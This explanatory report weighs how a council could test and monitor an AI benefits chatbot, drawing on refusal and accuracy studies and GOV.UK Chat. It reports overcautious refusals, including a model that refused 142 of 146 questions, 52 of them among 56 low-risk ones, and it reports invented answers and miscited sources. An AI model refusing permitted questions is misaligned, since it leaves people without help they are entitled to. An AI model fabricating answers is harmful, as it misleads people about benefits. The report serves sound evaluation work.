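Suppose a system gives no unsupported answers in 60 unanswerable cases. If its true rate were 5%, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The test is therefore only just strong enough to rule out a rate of 5%, and it can't rule out 3% or 4%. For *n* cases with no errors:

- highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

With 60 cases this gives 4.9%. Getting it down to 1% takes 299 cases.

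A good system can easily fail such a strict test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A council that wants to give good systems a fair chance of passing needs a longer test that allows a few errors.

Other formulas give slightly different answers. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report an upper limit of 3.7% when none of 100 cases fail and 1.18% when none of 320 do. They use Wilson intervals, which leave 2.5% of the uncertainty at each end instead of 5% at one end. With this method, a 1% limit requires 381 cases without a failure. Either method is acceptable if the council chooses it in advance.

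Both methods assume that the cases are independent, so a tester who makes 299 versions of Eve's form learns much less than one who writes 299 different cases.

System B, which had the lowest penalty over a wide range of weights, gave unsupported answers in 6 of 80 unanswerable cases (7.5%, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 15.4%). It clearly fails a limit of 1%. The result is inconclusive against a limit of 5%, so the council should run more cases before deciding.

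Repeated attempts weaken the test. A system whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five, even if each attempt uses new cases. The council should count and publish every attempt.

### The worst groups of cases

Dandapani and colleagues tested a system that answers questions from World Bank documents and should refuse anything else. It refused 35.0% of 200 trivia questions, with rates from 0% to 56% depending on the topic.

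The lowest refusal rates are also the least reliable. The system refused none of the five mythology questions, but its true refusal rate on that topic could still be as high as 45%. It refused 2 of 20 history questions, which is better evidence of a weakness. Even so, with 13 topics, one or two will probably look bad by chance.

The council can avoid this problem by naming the groups it cares about before the test and including enough cases from each. For the heating grant, these might be applicants with several reasons for denial, people who write in imperfect English, and people who request a waiver under R4. The council should publish the worst group's result beside the average. If only the waiver cases fail, it could launch the service and send all waiver questions to an officer.

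### Testing the whole system

A model's score on a public benchmark, such as the leading model's 76.9% on *Public Benefits Bench*, isn't enough to determine whether the council's service is safe, because the service also has a search component, filters and a prompt, each of which can cause errors and refusals.

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tests a system that lets employees question a company database in plain English. A language model writes a database query, and a program checks the query before running it. For example, it rejects a query that would show a manager another region's records or that leaves out a required filter. After a rejection, the model gets up to three chances to fix the query or decline.

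Pillai ran 40 difficult questions about US vehicle safety three times with each of four models:

| Model | Access or filter violations | Correct results | Correct refusals or requests for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 86% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 60% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 25% | 71% |

In simpler versions without the company's definitions or the checks, 7.5% to 13% of questions led to access violations, depending on the model. The checks therefore seem to protect access even when the model is weak. But the checks did not stop models from answering questions they should have refused. In all three runs, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for "year-over-year change", which the company had never defined.

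The zeros don't rule out violations, because Pillai scored the system with the same checks that the system uses to reject bad queries. If the checking program can't recognise a violation, it would miss it both times. Asking more questions would not fix this. The council would have to plant errors and see whether the checking program catches them.

The study also does not show that enforcement was necessary. Pillai tested a version with the company's definitions but no checks, and it violated access rules on 33% of an easier set of questions, but the model in that version never received those rules. In the main experiment, only 9 of 82 queries needed any revision, which suggests that much of the compliance came from simply telling the model the rules.

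For the heating grant, a program could block any letter to a May 2026 applicant that gives the savings limit as £5,000, but waivers under R4 would still need an officer.

Search can cause needless refusals too. When Pillai gave Claude Opus 4.8 descriptions of the whole database, it wrote a working query for 95.1% of the answerable questions in the main experiment. When a keyword search supplied only some of the descriptions, the figure fell to 64.6%, partly because the model rejected valid questions as unknown. A tester who looked only at the refusals might blame the model for a fault in the search.

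### Ten models and one set of questions

In *The Harness Is the Contract*, Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026) show how much refusals depend on what surrounds the model. They put 146 questions about public services and rules in South Australia to ten models. According to the benchmark, a system should refuse 16 of them. With only a general prompt, GPT-5.4-mini refused two and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 142.

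The researchers then added what they call a harness, which specifies which policies apply, limits the model's sources to an approved list, and requires the model to fill in a form that records whether it is refusing. With the harness, the models each refused between 10 and 42 questions, and the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates shrank from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. Of 56 low-risk questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 52 before the harness was added and none afterward.

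A council should not assume from this that the harness makes models refuse the right questions. On 43 of the 146 questions, the harness gave the model extra instructions based on the benchmark's own labels, including whether the model should refuse. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose this and repeat the analysis without those questions. The gap in refusal rates still narrows, but the models agree less about which questions to refuse than they did without the harness. All 16 questions that call for a refusal are among the 43, so the repeated analysis can't show whether the harness makes models correctly refuse more often.

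Sixteen questions is also a small sample, so a system that refused all of them could still fail to refuse up to 17% of such questions in use. Some of Claude Opus 4.7's refusals may have been sensible, since it had no documents to consult. The study is good evidence that two services can behave very differently on the same questions, and that changing the prompt and sources can greatly change a model's refusal rate, but it is weak evidence for buying this particular harness.

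### The UN computing centre's test

Dandapani and colleagues tested a complete service before its public release. The United Nations International Computing Centre had built it on Apertus, an open Swiss language model. For comparison, the researchers put GPT-5 into the same system with the same search component.

| Test | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses questions on World Bank topics that the documents can't answer (496) | 22.6% | 72.2% |
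| Refuses trivia questions (200) | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Refuses single-fact questions that it should answer (189) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Refuses questions that usually combine several passages and that it should answer (136) | 1.1% | 0.4% |

When the Apertus version was asked which character Richard Wilson played in the sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*, it answered that the documents did not give the name, then gave an invented one. On questions about World Bank projects, it sometimes attached a real citation to an answer about a different project. A user would find this error much harder to spot.

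The difference in refusals between the two models is convincing. The model that graded the out-of-scope refusals agreed with a human on 70 of 80 responses, and errors at that rate are unlikely to produce gaps of about 50 points. The low rates of needless refusal are less certain, because the two other models that graded them agreed with a human about refusals on only 66% and 63% of a sample. They agreed with a human about whether answers were correct only 54% and 59% of the time, so the study can't support a precise limit on wrong answers.

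Dandapani and colleagues call their evaluation independent, although three of the six authors work for the computing centre. But their findings are unflattering to the centre and give it a clear reason to add a check for out-of-scope questions before release. They also warn that the results apply only to the version they tested, and that the centre must rerun the test after any change to the model, search or filters.

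### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published less detail about a much larger service, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks.

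Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. Experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question.

The web pilot also exposed needless refusals. Some people got no answer because they phrased their questions in a way the system couldn't answer with confidence. The team responded by letting the system ask clarifying questions when a query was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

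If the 90% refers only to questions that received an answer, then out of 100 questions in scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. That is a useful estimate for someone planning a helpline. It is not enough to decide whether the service is safe, because several figures are missing:

- **Severity.** A missing link and a wrong income limit both count as inaccurate.
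- **Topics.** An average of 90% is compatible with 94% on nine-tenths of the questions and 54% on the rest.
- **Unsupported answers.** The 88% covers questions in scope. There is no figure for how often the system answers a question that the guidance leaves open.
- **Clarifying questions.** The rate may or may not count someone who gave up when the system asked for more detail.
- **Comparability.** The rise from 76% to 90% could partly reflect different questions or graders.

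Random error is a smaller concern. The team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the second pilot. If the 90% comes from a sample of about that size, its margin of error is less than two percentage points. The survey results are much less precise. The 73% of app users who found the service useful appear to be 33 of 45 people, which gives an interval from 59% to 84%.

The service became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially in May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gives no figures for it.

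Outsiders soon found errors. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked the chatbot whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. It told him that he would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit, but the scheme excludes people who earn more than £100,000. The conclusion may have been right at exactly £100,000, but the reason was false and could mislead anyone expecting a larger rise.

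Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* describes another case at a limit. The bot replied that a person earning £12,570 a year doesn't start paying tax, which is correct but could confuse someone who wants to know when tax begins. Neither test can give an error rate, because the testers chose a handful of questions, but both show what the council should look for in the missing 10%.

### Perfection, the website or a person

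If the council required a system to make no errors, it would never approve one, and it would also have to close its helpline, because the staff there make errors too. It is fairer to compare the system with what people would otherwise use, although that differs from person to person.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* compares GOV.UK Chat with waiting on a helpline or searching 80,000 web pages. It cites research suggesting that the service could answer up to half of callers' questions. This figure estimates how many calls the service could replace but doesn't measure whether callers would get better answers.

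Official guidance may be correct and still leave a reader with the wrong idea, so the council should compare what people conclude from the website and from the chatbot. It could give each to a different group, ask both groups whether Eve qualifies, and count the right answers. The Government Digital Service ran 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each. That format would suit this comparison, but the summary of the tests gives no success rates for either the chatbot or the website. The summary also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular AI assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures. That comparison matters too, because many people would ask one of those assistants instead.

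Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, claimed that the bot was "much more accurate than the human context". He may be right, but LBC's quotes from him include no accuracy figure for staff. State agencies in the US already re-examine samples of SNAP cases to measure payment errors, which provides a rough baseline for caseworkers. But those errors include mistakes by households, and the reviews don't measure the accuracy of advice given by telephone.

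The council could measure its own staff's accuracy by having callers put the test cases to the helpline, mixing the transcribed answers with the system's, and having experts grade them without knowing the source of each. It would need roughly 700 separate cases each for staff and the system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 90% accuracy. Even a smaller trial would show whether they make different kinds of mistakes. A faulty system could misquote a limit to everyone who asks, not just to one caller as a tired adviser might. Staff can also look up a person's file, which GOV.UK Chat can't do.

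Some people get no benefit from a higher average score. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that the service requires a fairly recent phone or tablet. On Android, people who navigate with an external keyboard couldn't select individual links in its replies, according to the app's accessibility statement of March 2026. Those links are the main safeguard against errors, so an accuracy of 90% carries more risk for people who can't open them. If the council cuts its helpline after launching a chatbot, people who can't use the chatbot will be worse off, however well it scores.

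### Monitoring after launch

Test cases can't cover everything people will ask, so approval should last only as long as live results stay within the limits. The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026) advises public bodies to use test results to decide whether to continue, change, pause or stop. The council should write down in advance which results would lead to a pause.

Random samples of conversations are the best source of evidence, because they include people who never noticed an error. Suppose caseworkers check 50 conversations a week, and the serious error rate at launch is 2%. If the rate rises to 6%, the expected number of serious errors rises from one a week to three, which is hard to tell from chance. Over four weeks, the expected number rises from 4 in 200 to 12. Pausing the service at nine serious errors in 200 would catch the rise about 85% of the time, with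 a false alarm in about 2% of four-week periods when the error rate had not changed.

Caseworkers should also check extra conversations about denials and waivers, where mistakes do the most harm, and a sample of the system's refusals to answer. They can follow up on a refusal to see whether the person reached an officer or gave up. The council should report these extra checks separately from the random sample.

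Complaints and appeals reveal serious problems that a small sample can miss, but they come late and mostly from people who suspect a mistake. If the system wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they may never apply, and so have no decision to appeal. A fall in complaints may therefore mean that the service has improved or that people have stopped trying. When an appeal succeeds, a caseworker should compare the reason for the reversal with the system's original explanation and add the case to the tests.

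One confirmed error can justify immediate action if the system is likely to repeat it. If the system quotes an expired savings limit, the council should correct the limit that day, search the logs for other people who received the same answer, and contact them if it can. Whether it can do this depends on what records it keeps. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat holds logs for 12 months but stores them separately from users' login identities. That protects privacy but may make it harder to warn someone about a wrong answer. The council could let applicants leave contact details for corrections.
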